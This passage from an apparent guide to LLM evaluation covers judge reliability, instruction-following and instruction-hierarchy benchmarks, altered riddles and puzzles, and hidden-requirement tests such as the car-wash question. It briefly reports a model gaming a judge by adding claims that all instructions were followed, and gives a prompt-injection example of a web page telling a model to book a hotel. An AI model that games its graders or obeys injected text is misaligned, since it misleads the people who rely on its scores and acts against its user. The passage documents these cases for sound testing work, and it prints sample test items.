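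A judge can miss violations or reject answers that comply, and the two error rates should be reported separately. For each of 500 constraints, Canaverde and colleagues had models write one answer meant to comply and another meant to violate the constraint. GPT-OSS 120B, the judge in their main experiments, caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those answers may have failed to comply, since people inspected only a subset. But if they all complied, and the judge's errors were independent, a perfect model would score only 69% (0.883³) on tasks with three constraints.

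He and colleagues compared judges using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a judge's positive verdicts are right with the share of true positives it finds. Their judge, o3-mini, scored 0.723 against human labels, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 with the same prompt. They also found that a model trained on a judge's verdicts learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which raised its marks without improving the answer. A tester can add a similar claim to some failing answers and see whether the verdicts change.

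Reading the disagreements between the judge and human raters may reveal a problem with the rubric rather than the judge. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two differed in the same direction on 176 answers, most of which followed one pattern. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", the model defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the raters did not. Once the researchers accounted for this pattern, agreement on instruction following was close to agreement on their other criteria. The remedy is to state in the rubric item what counts as following the instruction, then label the answers again.

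### How ComplexIF combines the two methods

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two sets of tasks, one checked by programs and the other mainly by LLM judges. The first has 1,245 conversations with four to ten user turns and one to three constraints from IFBench. The second has 1,471 tasks with a median of six rubric items, modelled on examples from AdvancedIF. Programs check about a fifth of those items, and judges check the rest.

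To build the program-checked tasks, Xu and colleagues took requests from existing tests and removed any rules about the form of the answer. One model then planned the user's side of a conversation, in which the user asked only for content. A model worked each constraint into one of the user's messages, and a program discarded the task if a number or quoted phrase had changed. Finally, a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) wrote the assistant's replies.

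The strong model then had up to eight attempts at the last reply, and the task was kept only if at least one attempt met every constraint. This removes tasks whose constraints contradict each other, but it can keep very hard ones. A task that the model has a 10% chance of solving on each attempt would pass the filter 57% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. Of 1,168 tasks analysed, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 tested models, which had one attempt each.

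Every tested model receives the same earlier conversation, including the prewritten replies, and is graded only on its final reply. Xu and colleagues therefore deleted 462 rubric items about earlier replies. The table gives task pass rates for seven of the models, with a separate column for each judge.

| Model | Reasoning | Program-checked | Judge: Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
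|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 48.4% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 31.5% | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | off | 28.8% | 67.6% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 26.2% | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | on | 25.6% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | medium | 18.2% | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | off | 11.9% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 57.4% |
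| Average of all 14 | | 25.1% | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the program-checked tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on the rubric tasks. In one program-checked task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". In one rubric task, the system prompt limited the model's knowledge of social media to early 2023 and required it to acknowledge this when asked about later trends. Gemini instead gave confident advice for June 2024.

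Models met 90.6% of rubric items on average, but the best model completed only 76.5% of tasks, averaged over the three judges. As with program-checked constraints, the task pass rate is usually the better main figure, while the item rate helps locate failures. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both for AdvancedIF. Its item rate pools items across all answers, so an answer with 20 items counts as much as ten answers with two each.

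The models completed an average of 33.4% of the program-checked tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two, and 12.5% of those with three. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints does not make each one harder to meet. The filter may have contributed to this result, because it kept a three-constraint task only if one attempt met all three constraints, which favours combinations of easier ones. Vasileva did not select her tasks by whether a model could solve them, and in her study each added constraint made the others harder to meet.

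Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the program-checked tasks and Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. Average output grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Most of the openly available models ran with reasoning off in the main comparison, which puts them at a disadvantage. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the table, although its sampling settings also differed.

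The benefit of reasoning may depend on where the instructions are. In AdvancedIF, cutting Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning to a minimum lowered its score on complex single prompts from 75.9% to 66.9%, but lowered its score on system prompts only from 53.8% to 52.9%.

### How much the choice of judge matters

All three judges in ComplexIF marked the same saved answers, so the differences between the last three columns of the table come only from the judges. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest. The average gap between those two judges, about 7 points, is much larger than the 1.8-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

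The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges, where 1 means an identical order. Their verdicts on individual items were less consistent. Pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the items they marked, but κ was only 0.53 to 0.64 because most items passed. Scores from different judges should not be compared, and a single verdict is weak evidence that a particular answer failed.

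Stable rankings do not show that the judges are right, since all three could share the same mistakes, and Xu and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it also wrote the rubric tasks, produced the attempts for the filter and served as a judge. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 6.0 points when it judges itself, 1.6 with GPT-5.5 as judge and 3.2 with GPT-OSS 120B, so self-judging does not fully explain its first place. The filter may also have favoured Claude, because it removed every task that Claude failed eight times in a row and did nothing similar for Gemini.

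### Do models lose track of earlier instructions?

In ComplexIF, conversation length had no detectable effect on how often models solved a task. Each additional turn changed the share of models that solved a task by +0.53 percentage points (standard error 0.46), so a fall of more than about two points between four and ten turns is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the first message about as often as those from recent messages. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no trend with the number of turns either, but they kept only conversations that at least three of six models had failed, which could hide a trend. Their scores are also for models from 2024.

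SEQUOR's results are very different. Its conversations last 50 turns, and a judge scores every reply. The average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26 points between the first turn and the last when the conversation started with one rule, and by 38 points when it started with three. The drop for one rule ranged from 4.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash to 54.5 for Gemma 3 4B.

The longer conversations are probably only part of the explanation. In one version of SEQUOR, a new rule replaced the old one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its initial level each time, then declined again within ten turns. The recovery suggests that a long conversation does not by itself prevent a model from following a new rule.

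SEQUOR and ComplexIF also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. SEQUOR keeps the model's own replies in the conversation, so one that breaks the rule may become an example for the next. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies. ComplexIF's user also keeps developing the same task, and the final request may be to revise a text that already follows the rules, whereas SEQUOR asks a new question each time, so the model has to apply the rule afresh. These explanations are plausible but untested. A direct test would run the same 50-turn conversations twice, once with the model's own replies and once with replies that all follow the rule.

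The rule may also have been cut from some models' input. When a SEQUOR conversation exceeded a model's input limit, Canaverde and colleagues gave the model only the most recent part, which could leave out the first message. This might have affected GPT-OSS 120B, whose conversations averaged 95,000 tokens with one rule. Such a cut is unlikely to explain the 40-point drop for Gemma 3 27B, because its conversations averaged 31,000 tokens and most of the models could take at least 128,000.

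SEQUOR says explicitly that a rule applies throughout the conversation, while ComplexIF assumes this even when the user attaches the rule to one request. People could reasonably disagree about whether "use two quoted words" still applies three messages later. The tester should either state how long a rule lasts or have people confirm that they understand it the same way.

In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single prompts and 73.9% when instructions carried over from earlier turns. The two groups use different tasks, so the lower score cannot be attributed to the conversation alone.

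### When instructions conflict

Sometimes a model cannot follow every instruction because two of them conflict. In an example from *IHEval* (2025), reproduced in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for at least three. The test then has to specify which instruction should prevail. *IHEval* ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user's current message, the earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as a web search. This order suits a product in which the developer sets limits and users work within them. If two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one.

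The test also has to define a good answer under that ranking. In the comma example, the user wants a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. A program that looks only for commas would pass a one-word refusal, so the rubric also needs items on the itinerary and its style. A short note explaining why there are no commas should be acceptable if the note has no commas either. But if the system prompt tells the model to keep its instructions secret, as another IHEval example does, such a note could break that rule.

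Some conflicts are only apparent. A model told to reply in English can still tell the user how to say "thank you" in Japanese. As with other questions, two people should agree on the right response before the test is run on any model.

A model may score low because it cannot perform the task, so IHEval also runs each task without the conflict. The final score is performance with the conflict divided by performance without it, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) explains. Suppose the system prompt forbids commas. One model avoids them 80% of the time normally and 40% of the time when the user asks for them, so its ratio is 0.5. Another model goes from 50% to 40%, so its ratio is 0.8, although both obey the system prompt equally often under conflict. The tester should report the two original rates along with the ratio.

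*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* found that telling the model which source has priority brought only limited gains on its own. Later tests also cover more realistic conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval supplies tool outputs written in advance, whereas a model in real use chooses which tools to run, and its actions can change what happens next. For example, a web page might tell the model to ignore the user and book a particular hotel. The scorer then has to check whether the model made the booking as well as what it told the user.

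## Changing a familiar question to see whether the model notices

The tests described so far measure whether a model follows instructions. Familiar questions that have been altered, such as the one about steel and feathers, measure whether the model answers the question in the prompt or the well-known original.

In another popular puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the tester deletes "more than the ball", the bat costs $1.00 and the ball costs 10 cents. A model that still answers 5 cents has probably reproduced the answer to the original puzzle.

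### Building a pair of questions

The best test questions are edited from familiar ones with distinctive answers, because the tester can then tell what kind of mistake the model made. In the edited puzzle, an answer of 5 cents suggests that the model answered the original, while 15 cents looks like an arithmetic mistake. The scorer should therefore record each wrong answer as well as the score.

The tester should make the smallest edit that changes the answer. If the tester also replaces the bat with a tennis racket and the price with $7.35, a failure could come from any of these changes. The edited question should also be no harder than the original, or the extra difficulty could explain a lower score.

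The original question stays in the test as a control, with the same settings and number of runs. A model that fails both versions may be unable to do the arithmetic. If it passes the original but fails the edited version, that is better evidence that it is relying on recall, so the two results should be scored together.

The tester then checks whether the model has memorised the original, usually by giving it the opening words and asking for the rest. Finally, people answer the questions, each seeing only one version of a pair. If many of them also answer the edited version wrongly, the question may be unclear.

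### The Riddle Riddle study

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, followed most of this procedure. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

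Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, giving 5,400 responses. The prompt described the questions as word problems and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. An LLM judge marked the responses, and its accuracy verdicts agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240 (κ ≥ 0.90). In a parallel experiment, 100 adults each answered three genuine and three edited riddles on paper, with no time limit.

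The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the edited ones. People did better on the edited riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. On the edited riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

The models' lead on genuine riddles is weak evidence of how well they reason. Riddles are meant to be hard for someone hearing them for the first time, and the researchers excluded only eight of the 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle. The human score on edited riddles is more useful because it shows that most people could answer them.

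The models differ widely, which the averages do not show. The last column gives the share of genuine riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| Respondent | Genuine riddles correct | Edited riddles correct | Riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
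| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles and lowest on the edited ones, so a tester who used only genuine riddles would have ranked it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only ten points lower on the edited riddles than on the genuine ones.

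The order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain because the test has only 30 riddles. Ten runs show how consistently a model answers each riddle, but they don't make up for the small number of riddles. For GPT-5.4, the 95% interval for accuracy on edited riddles runs from about 31% to 57%. Fascendini and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between riddles, which is better than treating all the responses as independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, argues that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, tend to be far too narrow on tests this small.

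The study also leaves open how the models would do in reasoning mode. Fascendini and colleagues say that none of the models used it, and that they switched it off for Qwen because its responses kept timing out. They left the other models on default settings. But Google's Pro models normally reason by default, so anyone repeating the study should check whether hidden reasoning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

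### Checking for memorised riddles

In the memorisation check, each model received the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and had to continue it word for word. Fascendini and colleagues chose 40% after a pilot. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

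They compared each continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1. If the continuation has n words, the real text has m, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has L, then:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

If the real ending has ten words and the model writes twelve, with nine matching in order, the score is 18/22, or 0.82. The study counted scores of at least 0.8 as near-verbatim. All nine models reached this level on a widely copied riddle about an echo, but none did on some of the others.

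Memorising a riddle made models more likely to solve the genuine version and less likely to solve the edited one. When a model's recall score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.43 times as high on the genuine version and 0.76 times as high on the edited version. A model that started with a 50% chance on each version would then have about a 59% chance on the genuine riddle and 43% on the edited one.

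This is the study's best evidence that remembering an answer can keep a model from giving the correct one. The analysis allowed for some models being better overall and some riddles being harder. Memorisation alone does not determine the score, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same share of riddles, but Gemini scored 51 points higher on the edited versions.

The check can also miss a model that has learned the answer without the exact wording. Qwen produced close paraphrases of many riddles but completed only one nearly word for word. A tester could instead show the model only the first half of a riddle and ask for the answer. If the model outputs that the horse's name is Sunday without being given the part about when the cowboy left, it is probably relying on memory.

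### Strict and permissive scoring

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per question, which they call strict scoring. While marking the responses, they found that some questions had other valid answers. For example, someone could explain the edited cowboy riddle by saying that the horse is named Sunday and the man left on Monday. This is needlessly complicated, but nothing in the question contradicts it. Their main results therefore use permissive scoring, which accepts a list of such alternatives.

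The choice between strict and permissive scoring made the most difference to people's scores on genuine riddles, which were 36.7% under strict scoring and 50.5% under permissive scoring. Their scores on edited riddles were 77.4% and 80.5%. Averaged over the nine models, the odds of a correct answer were about 14 times as high on genuine riddles as on edited ones under strict scoring, and 11 times as high under permissive scoring.

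The change in scoring is not a serious problem because the main finding holds either way. Collecting some human answers before finalizing the answer key could have revealed some of the alternative answers sooner.

Lenient scoring cannot fix a badly edited question. One genuine riddle gives a sentence about a railway crossing and asks whether the reader can spell "that" without any r's. The trick is to spell the word "that", not the sentence. The edited version changes "r's" to "t's", and the expected answer is no, because "that" contains a t. The study classes this as a literal answer, although it still depends on the original wordplay.

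### Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) built a larger set in a similar way. They started with 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by changing a number, a constraint or another detail. Many variants are deliberately trivial. In the usual water-jug puzzle, for example, the solver must measure four litres by pouring water between jugs. In one variant, a jug already holds exactly four litres, so no pouring is needed.

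They report near-perfect scores on the original puzzles but much lower ones on the variants. These are the scores that human markers gave six commercial models on the 149 variants:

| Company | Model labelled "thinking" | Score | Model labelled "non-thinking" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |

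Five smaller, openly available models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

The table suggests that reasoning helps but doesn't solve the problem. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each row compares two models that differ in more than reasoning. A cleaner test would run one model with reasoning on and off, as Xu and colleagues did when testing instruction following. The gains were also uneven. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved, while the corresponding figures for the Claude models were 37 and 25.

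Some failures are clear cases of recall. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days, yet GPT, Gemini and Claude all said the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

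The answer key for that Phantom Recall variant is also questionable. It lists the first room as safest because the fire is in a fireplace, which depends on the odd phrase "fireplace of raging fires". Even a model that reasoned correctly about the lions could fail. The Riddle Riddle study has a better version of the puzzle, in which one room is empty.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that people do much better than the models on the variants, but they report no human scores. Without those scores, it is hard to tell how many of the models' errors come from recall and how many from unclear questions. The Riddle Riddle study has far fewer items, but its human answers make its result easier to interpret.

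### Earlier tests

Researchers had been reporting similar failures since 2024. In May of that year, *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) presented questions on logic, space and language that people answer easily but that well-regarded models often got wrong.

Soon afterwards, Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) published *Alice in Wonderland*, a test built around one family question: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. With three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, but a model that copies the number of sisters from the question gets two. The wrong answer comes from a number in the prompt, and unlike the riddles, the question is not an edited version of a famous one. Testers can make as many versions as they need by changing N and M.

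RoR-Bench (2025) changed one condition in school-level problems. It reported that scores fell by about 60% for top models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before answering. Scores from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to current models, though. Other researchers have since made the same kind of edit to medical exam questions.

### GSM-Symbolic and the objections to it

The most disputed of these tests is *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates. A program then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that understood the original should also have been able to solve the new versions.

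Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, though by very different amounts. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of this could be chance. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, its score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For Gemma2-9b-it on the new versions, p is 0.791 and N is 100, which gives 4.1 percentage points. The standard deviation of its actual scores was only 3.0 points. Comparing each model separately, Ivanova and colleagues found that three did significantly worse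 on the new versions and one did significantly better.

They also object that the new questions use larger numbers. In one template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions could only have totals between 100 and 500. They estimate that this change alone would lower one small model's chance of getting the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate comes from a single template.

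Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of the paper. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so solving one version and failing another is a sign of weak reasoning even if the average score stays the same. When they changed only the names, so that the arithmetic was no harder, Gemma2-9b still failed some questions it had solved in their original form.

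This is a reasonable point about consistency, but it does not show that the model was recalling solutions. People also make occasional slips, and Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that these are very rare without measuring them.

In a check of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. The effect of this difference grows with the number of steps. In a problem with four independent calculations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. That explains some of the model's 7.9-point drop in accuracy, but probably not all of it.

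Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly available models. Their analysis does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Eight models showed a significant change. Larger numbers in the questions accounted for about half of the remaining significant results. For five of the eight models, the change was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Changing the numbers seems to hurt some small models, but these results do not support a general conclusion about whether LLMs reason.

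### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also built GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Unlike the usual changes to familiar questions, the added clause leaves the right answer the same, so the model fails by changing its answer.

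The drops were much larger than on GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, scored 77.4%. Despite their other objections, Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals.

Chance is therefore not a good explanation, but ambiguity might be. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a reader may reasonably assume that a detail matters because the question includes it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so its critics used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed.

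On the full set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper. On the 117 filtered questions, it fell by no more than two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the choice of questions seems to explain most of the difference, rather than progress between models, because GPT-4o was also one of the models in the original paper.

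The filter may also have been too strict. It removed a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, because a solver might use either price. Most people would probably use the current one. In a similar GSM-NoOp question, Liam asks what he should pay now, and a clause says prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices. If the filter removed clauses because models tend to misuse them, it also removed the errors the test was meant to find.

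The two LLM judges that labelled the clauses often disagreed (κ = 0.32), and one kept 36% of the questions while the other kept 12%. Neither the original test nor the rerun includes human answers, which would be the best way to settle the dispute. If nearly everyone answers 190 to the kiwi question, it is a fair test even though some models treat the clause as relevant.

### How these tests go wrong

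An edit that removes a trick can leave a question with two defensible answers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had this problem with their open-ended puzzles and rewrote 43 of them to offer a limited choice of answers. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. In the new version, the model chooses whether it is more likely that the dog is bald or that the river is frozen. This format is easier to score, but it also shows the model an answer it might never have found, so the two formats need separate scores.

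A reader may also take the edit for a typing error. In one Phantom Recall puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". According to the answer key, the ants cannot collide because they all move the same way. The models answered 3/4, which is the probability of a collision if each ant picks a direction at random. One model explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible guess about a clumsy sentence, and a user who had mistyped would want the model to make it.

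The bat-and-ball edit has the same weakness, because someone who knows the puzzle may think "more than the ball" is missing by accident. A clearer version is "The bat costs $1.00, and the ball costs the rest." Asking the human respondents whether anything in the question looks like a mistake will catch many such cases. The tester should count answers that include a note about correcting the wording separately from those that follow the original without comment.

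Edited questions also lose their value once they enter training data. Fascendini and colleagues published all 60 of their questions with the answers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues released the GSM-Symbolic templates and questions. A later model could pass because it has learned the edited version too. Keeping a test secret avoids this but makes it harder for others to check, as the dispute over GSM-NoOp shows. A tester could compromise by publishing a sample and keeping the rest private.

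A tester who has to use a published item can write a second edit. If the ball costs $1.00 more than the bat, the ball costs $1.05, which differs from the answers to both earlier versions. If a model passes the published edit but fails the new one, that would suggest overfitting, as with IFEval and IFBench. The original should also stay in the test, since a model trained on many edited riddles might start giving literal answers to genuine ones.

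## Testing for requirements the question leaves unstated

Testers can edit a familiar question only if one exists, but models also fail on new questions when they overlook an unstated requirement. Such requirements are common in everyday advice. For example, the nearest pharmacy is no use if it cannot fill the prescription. These questions often contain a salient cue, a detail that suggests the wrong answer, such as a short distance or a low price.

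### The car-wash question

The best-known example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Opper tested the question on 53 models a few days later, as Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper used no system prompt and required each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper asked every model once, and then ten more times.

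Eleven models chose "drive" on the single run, but only five did so on all ten repeats: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 chose "walk" every time, usually because the distance was short and walking saved fuel.

In the single run, 21% of answers were correct, close to the 20% in the repeats, but that run did not reliably predict how an individual model would do. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, answered correctly in the single run but in none of its ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 answered wrongly in the single run but correctly in six of its ten repeats.

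Ten runs per model are too few to support Wunderlich's claim that 33 models never get the question right. A model that answered wrongly in all ten could still choose "drive", the correct answer, up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

The stated reasons also matter. When Sonar chose "drive", it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the repeats it gave the same argument and concluded "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still chose walking. A scorer who looked only at the choices would have credited Sonar with understanding the question and missed how close Claude came to the right answer.

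### What the human answers show

Opper also had the company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 gave different answers to the same prompt and was right seven times out of ten, so Wunderlich concludes that it is about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure is the share of people who chose "drive", and it does not show how often one person would change their answer. Perhaps most people would choose "drive" every time and the rest would always choose "walk".

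It is also unclear why 28.5% of people chose "walk". Some probably pressed a button without reading the question. But for this to explain all the wrong answers, 57% of people would have had to choose at random, since half of them would have picked "drive" by luck. Others may have overlooked the car, as the models did, or understood the question differently.

The question leaves out the car's location. A reader might imagine it is already at the car wash, or that the person wants to check the queue first. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. People and models had only two options and could not choose "it depends", although the models could explain their choice.

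A better human test would include an easy question to catch people who are not reading and an "it depends" option with space to explain. The tester could also state that the car is parked at home. Doing so would make the question clearer but draw attention to the car, so the wordings with and without this detail need separate scores.

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

Even on a clear question, a model can answer "drive" without taking into account where the car has to be. It may give that answer whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To check for this, Li and colleagues compare the original question with one in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed, so walking is the better answer. The two questions form a matched pair, two versions that differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer.

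Scoring such pairs takes two numbers. Call driving the cautious action, because it is the one that satisfies the hidden requirement. Then p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. Li and colleagues combine them as follows:

S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = ½ × (p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S) / 2

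S, called selectivity, is 1 for a model that always changes its answer correctly. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its S is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The same model would score 100% on a test that contained only questions like the original.

GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case. On the 100 pairs described below, its p_A was 0.92 and its p_R was 0.31, so its S was 0.61 and its balanced accuracy was 80.5%. The usual score of 92% overstates its accuracy by 11.5 points. The usual score is too high whenever a model applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones.

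A tester should still report p_A and p_R separately. A model with p_A = 0.65 and p_R = 0.04 would also have an S of 0.61, but it would mostly make the opposite mistake, overlooking requirements that apply.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also looked at how distance affects the answer. They used seven openly available models, which let researchers read the probability of each possible next token. After each question they added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

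s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive". A score of 2.4, for example, means that it is about 11 times as probable. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

In all seven models, the car-wash score was lower than the coffee-shop score but fell with distance in much the same way, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. If the requirement alone decided the answer, the car-wash score would be negative and roughly the same at every distance.

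For example, at 10 metres Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for the coffee shop and 2.4 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 3 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 1 kilometre for the car wash. The need to take the car affected the answer, but the preference for walking outweighed it over short distances.

Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car-wash question at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving in all six wordings, but it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the correct answer.

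A score can fall with distance even when a model reasons well, since a sensible person might also be more certain about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a service or how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the scores again followed similar curves, yet most models favoured the correct option at every value. The shape of the curve gives some indication of how a model weighs the cue, but only the sign of the score shows which answer the model favours.

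The method also measures the answer a model would give before writing any reasoning. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B did so well here but chose "drive" in only one of ten runs in Opper's test, which also asked for a reason.

### Which requirements models miss

To find out whether the problem goes beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. It covers five types of hidden requirement:

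- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the suggested method cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: something makes the action unsuitable, such as a flat tyre on the car.
- Scope: the place does not offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station.
- Procedure: a necessary step is missing or the timing is wrong, such as going to a shop that is closed.

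Fourteen models each answered every prompt ten times, and an LLM judge graded the answers. On the 142 basic prompts in which a requirement applied, the models answered correctly 84.2% of the time. Presence was the hardest type, at 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.6% on presence, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%.

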